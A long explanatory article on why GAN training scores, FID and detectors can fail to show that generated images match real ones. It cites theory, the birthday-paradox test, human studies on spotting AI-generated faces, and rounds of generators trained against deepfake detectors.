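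where c is a fixed constant. With probability at least 1 − e^(−p), no setting of the parameters then beats a discriminator that always answers ½ by more than ε. Δ limits how much one item can contribute to the score. L and Lφ describe how sharply the discriminator's output responds to its parameters, and how sharply the score responds to that output. Both appear only inside the logarithm, so the number of images is roughly proportional to p/ε².

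The proof starts with a single discriminator, fixed before the images are sampled. Its average output on m random images will be close to its average on the whole real source, just as a random poll comes close to an election result. The chance of a large error shrinks exponentially as m grows.

But the discriminator is chosen during training, after the images are fixed, so it may be the one network for which this sample is misleading. Arora and colleagues therefore needed the averages to be accurate for every discriminator at once. There are infinitely many discriminators, but networks with nearly equal parameters give nearly equal outputs, so a finite list can include a close match for each one. The length of the list grows exponentially with p, apart from a logarithmic factor. The chance that any network on the list has an inaccurate average is at most the sum of the individual chances.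 To keep this sum small, m has to grow about as fast as p.

If each parameter is a 16-bit number and each discriminator answers only "real" or "generated", there are at most 2^(16p) different discriminators. For any one of them, the chance that its rate of "real" answers on the stock differs from its rate on real data by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). Multiplying this by 2^(16p) bounds the chance that at least one discriminator is off by that much, and the bound falls below 1 once m exceeds about 5.5p/ε². For a million parameters and an ε of 0.05, about 2.2 billion images are enough. No discriminator of that size can then be more than 52.5% accurate on single images, even though TV is close to 1, as it is for the copier.

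The theorem shows that a good score against a limited discriminator cannot guarantee variety. It does not show that real generators lack variety, because a stock of 2.2 billion images is still far larger than most image datasets. It also leaves open whether training ever produces a generator limited to such a stock. More training images would not help the discriminator, because it is limited by its size.

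An unlimited discriminator, by contrast, could perfectly separate two samples of photographs from the same source, because the samples have no image in common. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between them would be at its maximum. Arora and colleagues proved that the Wasserstein distance fails in the same way. For two samples from one bell curve in very many dimensions, scaled so that a typical point lies about 1 from the centre, the distance between the samples was at least 1.1, although the true distance is 0. A limited discriminator gives nearly the same score on a large enough sample as on the whole source. Limiting the discriminator's size therefore makes the training score reliable, but it also means that a generator that lacks variety can score well.

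### Counting images with the birthday paradox

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the birthday paradox to test trained generators for this lack of variety. In a room of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible birthdays. More generally, if N outcomes are equally likely, a repeat becomes likely after about √N draws. Arora and Zhang therefore generated a batch of s images, used an automatic similarity measure to find the 20 closest pairs, and inspected those pairs by eye for duplicates. If about half of such batches contain a duplicate, the generator produces at most about s² distinct images.

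| Generator and training data | Batch size at which half contain a duplicate | Implied number of distinct images |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, over 200,000 celebrity faces | 400 | 160,000 |
| ALI, the same faces | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Stacked GAN, cars (6,000 small photographs in the dataset) | 50 | 2,500 |
| Stacked GAN, ships (6,000 small photographs in the dataset) | 500 | 250,000 |

A "duplicate" here is a pair of images that a person would call the same picture, since exact pixel-for-pixel repeats practically never occur. A better similarity measure could only find more duplicates and lower the estimates. The closest training images looked clearly different from the duplicates, so the generators had produced new pictures rather than copies, but too few of them.

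Whether a million faces is a small number depends on the comparison. Arora and Zhang called it small compared with the practically endless variety of human faces. *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* (Webster, 2019) called the test crude and took its result as a sign that the number of faces could be quite large compared with the training set. Both descriptions fit the figures, but only the comparison with all human faces bears on perfect reproduction.

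Arora and Zhang also trained a series of DCGANs with larger and larger discriminators. The number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size and then levelled off. The growth matches the trend the theorem suggests, though they described the experiment as a crude first test. The counts are far below the billions in the example above, but they are consistent with the theorem, which gives a sufficient number of images. A smaller number may also be sufficient.

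The test can mislead when a generator produces one image far too often. If a single picture makes up 10% of the output, it will probably appear at least twice in 20 draws, however varied the rest is. In a similar case, 43 of 900 images from a DCGAN trained on bedrooms had the same corrupted noise pattern, while the closest clean pairs did not look alike. The test also failed on blurry images, because nobody could tell whether two of them showed the same face.

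Researchers have also found evidence of low variety without looking for duplicates, by training image classifiers on the output of GANs. *Are GANs Truly Distributive Learners?* (Aiylam, Alam and Wang, 2018), a set of MIT lecture notes, describes experiments in which hundreds of thousands of generated images were only about as useful for this training as a few hundred real ones.

ALI's higher count suggested that a different design might solve the problem. ALI trains an encoder alongside the generator. The encoder turns an image back into random numbers that could have produced it, and the discriminator judges the image and the numbers together. Arora, Risteski and Zhang, who later published the birthday test in *Do GANs learn the distribution?*, proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017) that this design has the same weakness. Their proof assumes that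 some pixels of a real image, such as every hundredth one, are pure noise. The encoder reads off those pixels, and the generator takes one of its stored images and writes its random numbers into the same places. Each image then comes with matching numbers, as in real training, but the numbers don't describe what the picture shows, and the generator still has a limited stock of images.

The judge in the birthday test compares hundreds of images with one another and can notice repeats, whereas the discriminator in the theorem judges one image at a time.

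### A generator that no efficient program could catch

The generator in the 2017 proof has to be larger than the discriminator because it stores its whole stock of samples. In *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) used an idea from cryptography to argue that even a discriminator much larger than the generator would not ensure that the generator learns the real distribution.

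A pseudorandom generator is a fixed procedure that stretches a short string of random bits, the seed, into a longer string that looks random. Suppose it turns 100 bits into 200. There are 2^200 strings of 200 bits, but the procedure can output at most 2^100 of them, so its distribution is almost as far as possible from a truly random one, with a TV of at least 1 − 2^(−100). A judge with unlimited time could run the procedure on all 2^100 seeds and check whether a given string appears. But if the procedure is good, no efficient program can tell its outputs from truly random strings noticeably better than by guessing.

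Chen and colleagues turned this into an image generator. They took a network that produces the target distribution exactly from random input and gave it pseudorandom input instead. Any efficient discriminator that could tell its images from the target could also tell pseudorandom bits from random ones, and no such discriminator exists if the pseudorandom generator is secure. The images nevertheless stay a fixed Wasserstein distance from the target, because the short seed allows too few distinct images. This holds for any target that is not concentrated around a small number of images. The training score therefore can't distinguish the faulty generator from the original network, which is perfect.

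A discriminator is "efficient" if its size, its depth and the sharpness of its response grow no faster than a fixed power of the seed length. The faulty generator needs only a fixed number of layers, so the discriminators can be far larger and deeper than it is.

The result depends on an unproven assumption, that *local* pseudorandom generators exist. In a local generator, each output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits, such as five, however long the seed is, which keeps the neural network simple. The output must be longer than the seed by a polynomial factor, and no polynomial-size circuit may distinguish it from random bits with more than negligible advantage. Chen and colleagues called the assumption widely believed, because several broad families of attack provably fail against the leading candidate, proposed by the cryptographer Oded Goldreich. Proving the assumption would settle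 P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science.

They also tried the candidate in practice. To produce each output bit, their version picks five seed bits, adds three of them to the product of the other two, and records whether the total is odd. A discriminator trained in the usual way could not tell the output from random bits. They acknowledged that a better-trained discriminator might have succeeded.

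Chen and colleagues built their generator deliberately, and nothing suggests that ordinary training would produce one like it. It fails only the strictest standard, a total variation distance of 0, and this would be harmless in most uses because no efficient detector could distinguish its output from real data. The 2017 generator that draws from a limited stock of images is a more practical concern, because a larger discriminator or a birthday test can expose it.

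*Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (Bai and colleagues, 2018) showed that adversarial training can in principle learn a distribution from a reasonable number of samples if the discriminators are particularly good at telling apart the outputs of the generators in use. Chen and colleagues replied that the known guarantees of this kind either weaken badly as the data's dimension grows or need strong assumptions, for example that each output can be traced back to a single input.

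### FID can prefer noise to a clean image

Many developers now tune a finished generator directly against measures such as FID. The judge is then a fixed formula applied to a pretrained encoder's features, and it also fails to detect some flaws.

One gap in FID is that it uses only the mean and covariance of the features. For a single feature, FID adds the squared difference between the means to the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the feature is −1 or 1, equally often, in real images, and follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in generated ones. Both sets have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the distance is 0, although the generated values are almost never exactly −1 or 1.

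The encoder can miss differences too. FID uses Inception, a network trained to classify photographs. In *AdvFD* (August 2026), Gao, Zhou and colleagues froze a generator and trained a single noise pattern to add to all its images, solely to lower FID. The noise was plainly visible, yet it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56.

The same effect appeared in ordinary tuning. Between 50,000 and 75,000 updates against Inception, one generator's distance from real images fell by 29.4% in Inception's features but rose by 8.5% in the features of CLIP, an encoder not used in the training.

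A low FID can even be a warning sign. Gao and colleagues report that 50,000 held-out real photographs score 1.68 against the training photographs, while several tuned generators score below 0.8. Those generators match the training set's averages more closely than new real photographs do, but a perfect generator would match them only about as closely as new photographs.

### From one encoder to ten

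Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*, published in July 2026, replaced the formula as well as the encoder. Their comparison, called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), starts from a measure of similarity between the features x and y of two images:

k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|² / 2σ²)

The similarity is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. The squared MMD is the average similarity between two real images, plus the average between two generated images, minus twice the average between a real and a generated image. It is 0 only if the two sets of features have the same distribution. In the example above, where FID's formula gives 0, the squared MMD with σ = 1 is 0.57 + 0.58 − 1.10, which is about 0.04 when calculated from the unrounded terms.

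At each update, the generator produces a batch of 5,120 images. The update moves their features towards those of real images and away from one another, which keeps the generator from making only the most common kinds of picture. A summary of all 1.28 million training photographs, computed once, stands in for the real images. The encoders stay fixed and there is no adversary, so training is ordinary minimisation and cannot circle as the Dirac-GAN does.

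Feng and colleagues first matched a single encoder, DINOv2, which they chose because its features capture image content much better than Inception's do. They scored the results with a different measure, the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects the features onto many random directions and compares the sorted values along each. They divided this distance by the one for held-out real photographs, which therefore score 1.00. After 1,000 updates the generator's score had fallen from 1.81 to 1.01, so by this measure its images were practically as close to the training photographs as new real ones. Some were convincing, including a lizard that was hard to tell from a photograph, but a typewriter still had an implausible arrangement of keys.

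Feng and colleagues conclude that matching real images in any single encoder's features is not enough. The generated images scored about as well as real photographs despite an obvious fault in the typewriters, perhaps because DINOv2's features hardly depend on how the keys are arranged. A simpler possible explanation is that the score covers all 1,000 ImageNet categories, so even a large error in one of them would barely change it.

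Next they matched ten encoders at once. Equal weights let the generator improve mainly on the easy encoders, so they gave more weight to those on which it was furthest from real photographs, and none to those on which it already scored as well as real photographs. In a short comparison, the worst encoder's score fell from 4.83 to 3.49 with this weighting and to 4.06 with equal weights, while the average scores were almost the same.

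The finished generator averaged 1.30 over 14 encoders, compared with 2.05 for the previous best. That earlier generator had scored between 0.60 and 0.67 on three of the encoders, closer than real photographs, but remained far away on most of the others. On the four encoders not used in the new training, the average fell from 1.98 to 1.54.

An automatic predictor of human preference also scored the new generator's image above its predecessor's in 71.2% of matched pairs. But it scored the new images above real photographs in 63.6% of comparisons, so its scores can't show that the pictures are realistic, though they may show which ones people would like.

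### An encoder that keeps learning

Gao and colleagues kept the mean-and-covariance formula but changed the encoder. They first tuned generators against three fixed encoders, then added a fourth that continues to learn. In each round, the generator changes to reduce the distance between the features of its images and those of real images, and the fourth encoder then changes to increase it. If generated images differ from real ones in a way the fourth encoder misses, it can learn to detect the difference.

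This brings back the discriminator in a new form, and Gao and colleagues describe it as a "GAN-like game". This encoder gives each image a list of features rather than the single score an ordinary discriminator gives, and a fixed formula compares the two collections.

The encoder could increase the distance just by making all its features larger, since doubling every feature quadruples the distance without revealing anything new about the images. Gao and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the features so that those of real images always have about the same spread. Without the rescaling, training broke down and FID rose to 10.69.

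They measured success on three encoders that neither the fixed nor the learning part used. The table gives the average distance across the three encoders, scaled so that real photographs score 1.00.

| Generator | Tuned on fixed encoders | With the learning encoder added |
|---|---|---|
| JiT-B (small) | 8.45 | 6.03 |
| JiT-L (medium) | 5.46 | 3.20 |
| JiT-H (large) | 4.44 | 2.93 |
| pMF-L (medium) | 2.72 | 2.57 |
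| pMF-H (large) | 2.69 | 2.50 |

FID barely reflected some of these changes. For JiT-L, it fell only from 0.77 to 0.73, while the distance measured with the other three encoders fell by 41%.

The improvement comes from training the fourth encoder. When Gao and colleagues added the same encoder but kept it fixed, all their measures got worse. Adversarial training alone was not enough either. On JiT-B, an ordinary discriminator that scores small image patches lowered FID from 1.00 to 0.90 but raised the distance on the three unused encoders from 8.45 to 8.90. The encoder's starting parameters also mattered, since an encoder that began with random ones lowered that distance only to 7.63.

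### Whether a better judge closes the gap

One possible explanation for all these failures is that the judges were too weak. If so, a judge with more encoders, or one that keeps learning, would leave the generator nothing to exploit. Both 2026 studies partly support this. Their generators came closer to real photographs even when measured with encoders not used in the new training, which would not have happened if they had only learned to exploit a larger set of judges.

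However, much of the progress did not carry over to encoders left out of training. Based on the published averages for Feng and colleagues' generator, its score on the ten training encoders fell from about 2.08 to 1.20, which removed about 80% of the excess over real photographs. On the four encoders left out, the same calculation gives a 45% reduction. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the learning encoder helped much less when the generator was already good, with a benefit of 7% for pMF-H.

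Feng and colleagues also argue that the combined distance across a varied enough set of encoders can be 0 only when the generated distribution is identical to the real one. This holds only if the encoders together preserve every difference between images that matters. Even then, the researchers' training method matches each encoder's features separately, and two distributions can agree on each feature but differ in how the features occur together. For example, two fair coins each land heads half the time whether they are tossed independently or glued together so that they always match, so detecting the difference requires looking at both coins at once.

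None of these generators reached 1.00 on the encoders left out of training, so we don't know whether one that did would still draw faulty typewriters. The encoders are also an easy test, because they were trained to describe what pictures show and never to recognise generated images. A detector trained on the generator's own output, especially in successive rounds, could pick up differences that all 14 encoders miss.

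## Generated faces that pass with people and fail with detectors

Most people cannot distinguish StyleGAN2's faces from photographs, even when they know that half of the pictures are fake. However, detectors trained on StyleGAN2's output recognise more than 99% of it as generated.

### Judging StyleGAN2 faces by eye

For *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (2022), Nightingale and Farid matched 400 StyleGAN2 faces with 400 photographs of real people of similar age, race, gender and general appearance. They paid 315 people online to judge, one face at a time, whether each was real or synthetic. Each person saw 128 faces, half of them real (Farid, *How realistic are AI-generated faces?*). Their average accuracy was 48.2%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. A second group of 219 people, who first studied typical rendering errors and were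 told after each answer whether it was right, reached 59.0%. In a third experiment, people rated the synthetic faces as more trustworthy than the real ones.

No judge can be more accurate than (1 + TV)/2, so an accuracy of 59% means that TV is at least 0.18 and that the trained group had found a real difference. The clues Farid describes include mismatched earrings, glasses whose two sides differ, and physically implausible structures in the background. Viewers miss these because they look mostly at the eyes and mouth.

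StyleGAN faces also always have their eyes at the same height and the same distance apart. Someone who sees one face at a time will hardly notice this, but a program can measure it immediately. The generator correctly reproduces the alignment of its training photographs, so this regularity only distinguishes its faces from unaligned snapshots.

Super-recognisers, who are unusually good at recognising faces, are only a little better than other people at spotting generated ones. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* compared them with people of typical ability. Without training, super-recognisers caught 41% of the synthetic faces and typical participants caught 31%, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Faces Fool Most People, But Photo Training Improves Detection* (2025). In separate groups given five minutes of instruction on errors such as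 unnatural hair or the wrong number of teeth, super-recognisers caught 64% and typical participants caught 51%. These figures don't measure how often participants called a real face fake.

People caught 31% of the generated faces, which suggests that they tend to mistake such faces for real ones. Psychologists call this AI hyperrealism. One explanation is that generated faces look more average and familiar than real ones and are less memorable.

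Dawel, George and colleagues built a training method on this impression in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (2026). They drew people's attention to six qualities of a face. Generated faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive than real ones, and less expressive, distinctive and memorable, as Macdonald (2026) explains in *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces*. All 45 participants improved. Their mean accuracy nearly doubled, and the best came close to perfect. A control group that took the test twice showed that practice alone did not explain the gains.

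Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the group's starting accuracy cannot have been much above 50%. Dawel says in PetaPixel's *You're Trying to Spot AI-Generated Faces Wrong* (2026) that untrained people often take symmetry, good proportions and attractiveness for signs of a real person. They notice an actual difference between real and generated faces but interpret it the wrong way round.

People can therefore score below 50% on images that are quite easy to separate. In the first experiment of *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, participants called 38% of the real photographs synthetic, but only 20% of the faces made with ChatGPT. Their accuracy was 41%. Reversing every answer would have raised it to 59%, the same as Nightingale and Farid's trained group. The gap of 18 percentage points between the two "synthetic" rates means that TV is at least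 0.18, allowing for sampling error, even though participants could not tell which images were real.

Dawel and colleagues used only StyleGAN faces and do not yet know whether the training works on faces from other generators. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* gives a reason to doubt that it does. It tested 172 people on real faces and faces from a diffusion model, and they judged the real faces to be real significantly more often than the generated ones. They also rated the generated faces slightly more distinctive than the real ones (3.18 against 3.05), the opposite of the StyleGAN pattern. Someone trained to treat a distinctive face as human would be slightly worse at judging these images, though the other five qualities might still help.

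### Four tests on newer images

Before any formal study, Farid had the impression that early text-to-image diffusion models made slightly less convincing faces than StyleGAN2. Later studies used far more varied pictures, and accuracy ranged from five correct answers in six to close to chance.

In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed an online quiz that Microsoft ran. More than 12,500 people around the world made about 287,000 judgments, and 62% were correct. According to TechSpot, each game had 15 images drawn at random from stock photo libraries and various AI models. Players did best on pictures of people, with 65% correct, and struggled with natural and urban landscapes. A detector Microsoft was developing reportedly scored 95%. The players had chosen to take a quiz about fake images, so they may not represent the public.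 The 62% is also an average over old and new generators, so it is weak evidence of how well people can spot images from the best ones.

People did better in a still larger experiment. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, collected 749,828 judgments from 50,444 people on 149 photographs and 450 images from Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. The pictures ranged from single portraits to candid groups. People were right about five times in six, according to Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* (2025). Kamali and colleagues had made more than 3,000 images in 2024 and kept only those that did not look generated at first glance, which made the test harder. They also randomly varied how long each picture stayed on the screen, from one second to unlimited, and people did better with more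 time.

In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) set out to make a harder test. He took photographs that each showed one man or woman from a large collection of captioned web images and used their captions as prompts for Midjourney v7. He ran each prompt several times and chose the most realistic results by hand. The set had 120 images, and each session showed 20 of them. Over 233 sessions, 165 people averaged 53.76% accuracy, with 55.76% on photographs and 51.78% on generated images. The average is about four standard errors above 50%, so they did better than guessing, but only slightly. Accuracy on individual images ranged from 26% to 87%.

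Pavão recruited participants largely through personal and professional networks and expects them to know more about AI than most people, so the public might do worse. Participants took 7.3 seconds per image on average, and quick answers were little better than guesses. Accuracy rose with the time taken, as Kamali and colleagues also found when they controlled the time.

The two studies alone cannot show that generators improved between 2024 and 2025, because the subjects of the pictures and the selection methods also changed. Das's *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, published by the research group Epoch AI, compares generators from different years more directly. US adults identified images from early Midjourney models as AI-generated about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time.

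When images are hand-picked, such a test measures the selection as well as the generator. A person discarded Midjourney's failures before Pavão's participants judged the images, and Pavão noted that many of the discarded images still looked artificial or stylised. This selection reasonably represents what people post online, since they also choose their best attempts. A perfect generator would not need it, because its failures would be no more common than a camera's.

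### How enlarging an image leaves a pattern

Detectors can use differences that people don't see. In the GANs of that period, one source of these differences was upsampling, which turns a small grid of values into a larger one. StyleGAN2 starts from a 4 × 4 grid and repeatedly doubles its width and height until it reaches the full image size.

Doubling the length of a row of values means adding a new value between each pair of old ones. A common method inserts zeros and then applies a filter, which replaces each value with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours. For example, a row of even brightness, 5, 5, 5, 5, becomes 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0 when zeros are inserted. This equals an even brightness of 2.5 plus a pattern that alternates between +2.5 and −2.5 from one pixel to the next. If the filter adds half of each neighbour to every value, the alternation disappears and every value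 is 5 again, except for the last.

But training sets the filter's weights and doesn't guarantee that they are exactly right. If the filter adds 0.45 of each neighbour instead of 0.5, the row becomes 5, 4.5, 5, 4.5. The ripple would usually be much fainter in an actual generated image, but it would recur at the same spacing across the whole image and in every image from that generator.

Even the exact filter works perfectly only for even brightness. Any row of pixels is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the frequency spectrum records how strong each wave is. Inserting zeros gives every wave with f cycles per pixel an equally strong copy at ½ − f cycles per pixel. The filter with weights ½, 1, ½ then has the following effect:

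original wave: multiplied by 1 + cos(2πf)

copy: multiplied by 1 − cos(2πf)

At f = 0, which is uniform brightness, the copy vanishes. For a wave 16 pixels long, f is 1/16 and the two factors are 1.92 and 0.08, so the copy is about 4% as strong as the original. For a wave 8 pixels long, it is 17% as strong. Longer filters do better, but no filter of finite length removes every copy and leaves every original wave intact.

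After several doublings in both directions, the copies form a regular grid of bright points in the image's spectrum. An unprocessed photograph has no such grid because its spectrum mostly fades smoothly towards the high frequencies. In 2020, Frank and colleagues found these grids in images from several GANs and traced them to upsampling. The same year, Durall, Keuper and Keuper showed that GANs with common upsampling methods failed to reproduce the spectrum of real images, and proposed adding a spectral penalty to the generator's training.

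A generator's later layers could learn to cancel the copies. The unlimited discriminator assumed in the 2014 theorem would force them to, but the discriminators used in practice evidently let enough of the pattern remain for a later detector to find.

### From one generator to the next

If many generators leave similar traces, a detector trained on one should also work on others. Wang and colleagues tested this in *CNN-Generated Images Are Surprisingly Easy to Spot... for Now* (2020). They trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, to recognise images from a single generator, ProGAN, a forerunner of StyleGAN. The network also recognised images from GANs of other designs that it had never seen. They concluded that detecting GAN images in general was fairly straightforward, at least if nobody altered them afterwards.

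Other researchers soon disputed this, finding that the detector did worse on GANs newer than those in its training data. Kamali and colleagues also cite a study in which simple blurring and resizing weakened the traces in the spectrum and noticeably lowered detectors' accuracy.

According to Kamali and colleagues' review, detectors trained on GAN images tend to miss diffusion images, and methods based on GANs' frequency patterns don't carry over to them either. Diffusion images have different statistical regularities, which a detector can learn if it trains on them, but some of the cropping and compression that images go through online removes these regularities. The grid in the spectrum was therefore a fault of one family of generators, not a general mark of synthetic images.

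The main weakness of ready-made detectors is now that they transfer poorly to images unlike their training data. In *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 16 detection methods, without retraining them, on 2.6 million images from 12 datasets and 291 generators. The best method was 75.0% accurate and the worst 37.5%. No method worked everywhere, and accuracy depended heavily on how closely a detector's training data resembled the test images. These figures are weak evidence of how close current generators are to real photographs, because a detector trained on a particular generator's output might do far better.

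### Five rounds of generators and detectors

A developer might try to remove the remaining differences by training the next generator against the detectors that found them. Pathak and Dufour describe an early attempt by Chai and colleagues, who adjusted a trained GAN to fool a detector. The detector's accuracy dropped sharply, but a second detector, trained on the adjusted generator's images, regained the lost accuracy.

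Pathak and Dufour (2023), in *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated “knowledge gaps”*, repeated the contest for five rounds with many generators in each. In the first round, they trained a pool of StyleGAN2 generators in the normal way on a standard set of face photographs, starting each generator from different random weights. They then froze the generators and trained ResNet-50 detectors, also from random weights, on equal numbers of photographs and generated images.

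In each later round, Pathak and Dufour started with a new pool of generators. They trained these to fool their own discriminators, as usual, and also one detector from every earlier round. The earlier detectors acted as extra discriminators but were frozen, so they no longer learned. Pathak and Dufour then trained new detectors on the new images.

The researchers trained each detector on images from 15 generators and tested it on images from 10 others from the same round. To detect the test images, it had to learn features that separately trained generators had in common. The researchers also tested the generators against detectors that were not used to train them, so a generator could not succeed just by exploiting weaknesses specific to one network.

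Several generators were necessary because a detector trained on images from one StyleGAN2 did not reliably recognise images from another. The exception was images made with the truncation trick, which developers often use to improve StyleGAN2's pictures, though it makes them less varied. With this trick, a detector trained on images from one generator recognised images from the others almost perfectly. Pathak and Dufour did not use the trick in their main experiment.

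The table gives the percentage of generated images that the detectors caught. All the detectors were at least 95% accurate on new photographs.

| Detectors from | Round 1 images | Round 2 images | Round 3 images | Round 4 images | Round 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 99.3 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Round 2 | 0.0 | 99.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Round 3 | 0.1 | 73.4 | 95.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
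| Round 4 | 0.4 | 86.8 | 18.4 | 93.1 | 1.8 |
| Round 5 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 51.0 | 6.8 | 85.8 |
| FID of the images | 36.98 | 36.62 | 36.67 | 36.39 | 36.83 |

Every generation evaded all the earlier detectors. No earlier detector caught more than 5.3% of the newer images, which is about what a detector that wrongly flags up to 5% of real photographs would catch by chance. The generators learned to evade the detectors early in training, and training took no longer than before.

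New detectors still caught most of the new images each time. In the fifth round they caught 85.8% while flagging at most 5% of photographs, so TV was at least about 0.81. Four rounds of training against additional detectors had removed the particular differences that the old detectors used, but the generators were still far from the real distribution.

Image quality did not change. FID stayed near 37 throughout, and Pathak and Dufour saw no decline when they inspected the pictures. FID can miss even visible flaws, so a steady score alone is weak evidence that quality held. The score was also much higher than the 3.78 that Huang and colleagues list for StyleGAN2 on faces. FID scores from different set-ups are hard to compare, but these may not have been the most realistic faces StyleGAN2 can produce.

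The detectors from rounds 2 to 5 caught less than 1% of the images from round 1, which came from an unmodified StyleGAN2. A detector learns whatever separates the fakes it was trained on from photographs, and the first generators did not leave the traces that the later ones did. Someone who always replaced the old detector with the newest would therefore miss almost all of the oldest fakes. Keeping all five detectors would catch most images from every round, but their combined false alarms could reach 25% of real photographs in the worst case.

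### The same new faults in separate generators

Pathak and Dufour were more surprised that the new generators shared the same faults than that they had faults at all. A detector trained on 15 of the generators in a pool caught nearly all of the images from the other ten in the second round, and most of them even in the fifth. The generators had started from different random weights and trained separately, so each could have escaped the old detectors in a different way. The new detector would then have failed on the ten it wasn't trained on.

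Pathak and Dufour call this an "artifact preference". StyleGAN2 generators trained on these faces seem to produce one set of artifacts most readily, and if a detector rules out that set, they all switch to the same second set, and then to a third. All the generators have the same network design and training data, so these presumably determine the order, though the experiment doesn't show how.

A variation on the experiment supports this idea. When the generators had to fool only the detector from the previous round, they succeeded, but the detector from two rounds earlier could easily recognise their images. The generators were alternating between two sets of artifacts, returning to the first as soon as training no longer penalised it. The Dirac-GAN circles for a related reason, since its discriminator also keeps no record of mistakes the generator has stopped making.

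### Detectors of other designs

In the five-round experiment, all the detectors were ResNet-50 networks. Pathak and Dufour also trained second-round generators against Inception-v3, which is nearly as large, and MobileNetV2, which has about a tenth as many parameters. They then tested each generator on detectors that were not used in its training, covering all three designs. The table gives the average percentage of generated images detected.

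| Detector used in the test | Generators trained to fool ResNet-50 | Trained to fool Inception-v3 | Trained to fool MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5 | 74 | 50 |
| Inception-v3 | 51 | 16 | 53 |
| MobileNetV2 | 31 | 36 | 41 |

Generators that could fool one ResNet-50 detector could fool practically any other ResNet-50 detector, but Inception-v3 detectors still caught half of their images. ResNet-50 detectors caught 74% of the images from generators that could fool Inception-v3. The two networks are about the same size, so capacity alone can't explain the difference. Each design seems to pick up its own set of artifacts, many of which the other misses.

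MobileNetV2 is the exception, because a generator trained to fool one MobileNetV2 detector often failed to fool another. Pathak and Dufour compared ten of these detectors pair by pair and found that they fell into groups. In one group of six, a generator that fooled any member usually fooled the rest. These six still detected at least 98% of the images from generators trained to fool either of two detectors outside the group.

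Pathak and Dufour suggest that a small network can learn only some of the available artifacts, and that which ones it learns depends on its random starting weights. When they trained a generator against several MobileNetV2 detectors at once, the generator also began to fool detectors it had not been trained against.

Like ROAD's generator, these generators mainly corrected the flaws their own discriminator could detect. A second detector of a different design is therefore more useful for detecting fakes than another copy of the first.

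### Handwritten digits

Pathak and Dufour first ran a smaller version of the experiment, using a simple DCGAN that generates handwritten digits, and its results differed from those of the larger one. Detectors were easy to train, and those trained on images from just one generator also worked well on images from others. The second-round generators could not evade them.

A DCGAN learned to fool the detector used in its training if that detector had enough weight in its score. Other detectors from the same round still recognised its images as generated. When Pathak and Dufour increased the detector's weight further, the digits became malformed.

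They do not explain the contrast with StyleGAN2. Perhaps a small network drawing simple shapes has few ways to make a convincing digit, and all of them leave the same traces. A large network producing detailed faces has far more freedom, so it may be able to replace one set of artifacts with another without losing quality. But the two experiments use different data, generators and detectors, so they can't show which of these differences matters.

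### Reading a trend into five rounds

The catch rate of new detectors fell from 99.3% to 85.8% over the five rounds, but five figures are too few to show whether it would keep falling. A straight line fitted to them would reach the false-alarm rate after about 25 more rounds. The falls were larger towards the end, which could mean the decline would be faster, but a curve that levels off at 80% would fit the figures just as well.

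The figures also became less certain, with the standard deviation rising from 0.2 percentage points in the first round to 11.2 in the fifth, which is more than the drop from the fourth round to the fifth. All five rounds came from a single sequence with one generator design, one set of photographs and one detector design. Pathak and Dufour expect GANs in general to behave this way, but have not tested this. More rounds would take a lot of computation, since each requires training at least 25 new generators.

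They read the decline only as a hint that the process does not continue indefinitely. They think the separately trained generators may have begun to produce different artifacts. A detector trained on 15 of them would then do worse on the other ten, even if each generator's images were still as easy to recognise for a detector trained on that generator. Training a detector on images from one fifth-round generator and testing it on new images from the same generator would help distinguish the two possibilities. If it caught nearly all of them, the falling catch rate would be a sign of growing variety among the generators rather than progress towards real photographs.

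## How image size and variety affect detection: a test on nineteen datasets

A generated image can match real photographs closely at every pixel and still be easy to detect, because a detector can combine evidence from all the pixels. Agarwal and Varshney (2019), in *Limits of Deepfake Detection*, calculated how quickly this evidence builds up.

### How small differences add up

Agarwal and Varshney treated an image as n independent pixel values, all drawn from a distribution P if the image is real and from Q if it is generated. The detector knows both distributions. For each pixel, it computes the ratio P(x)/Q(x), which is above 1 when the value is more common in real images, and then multiplies the ratios. If P and Q are almost the same, every ratio is close to 1 and one pixel gives almost no information. But the product of a million ratios that tend to be slightly above 1 can be huge.

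The average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over real pixels is the divergence KL(P‖Q). Suppose the detector may flag only a fixed share of real images. By a standard theorem, the share of fakes it misses then shrinks roughly as exp(−n · KL(P‖Q)) when n is large. The divergence is always at least 2TV², where TV is the total variation distance for a single pixel, which gives

share of fakes missed ≤ exp(−2n · TV²)

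For an image with a million pixels and a per-pixel TV of 0.001, the exponent is −2 and the bound is 0.135. Tripling the per-pixel TV to 0.003 makes the exponent nine times as large, at −18, and lowers the bound to about 0.000000015.

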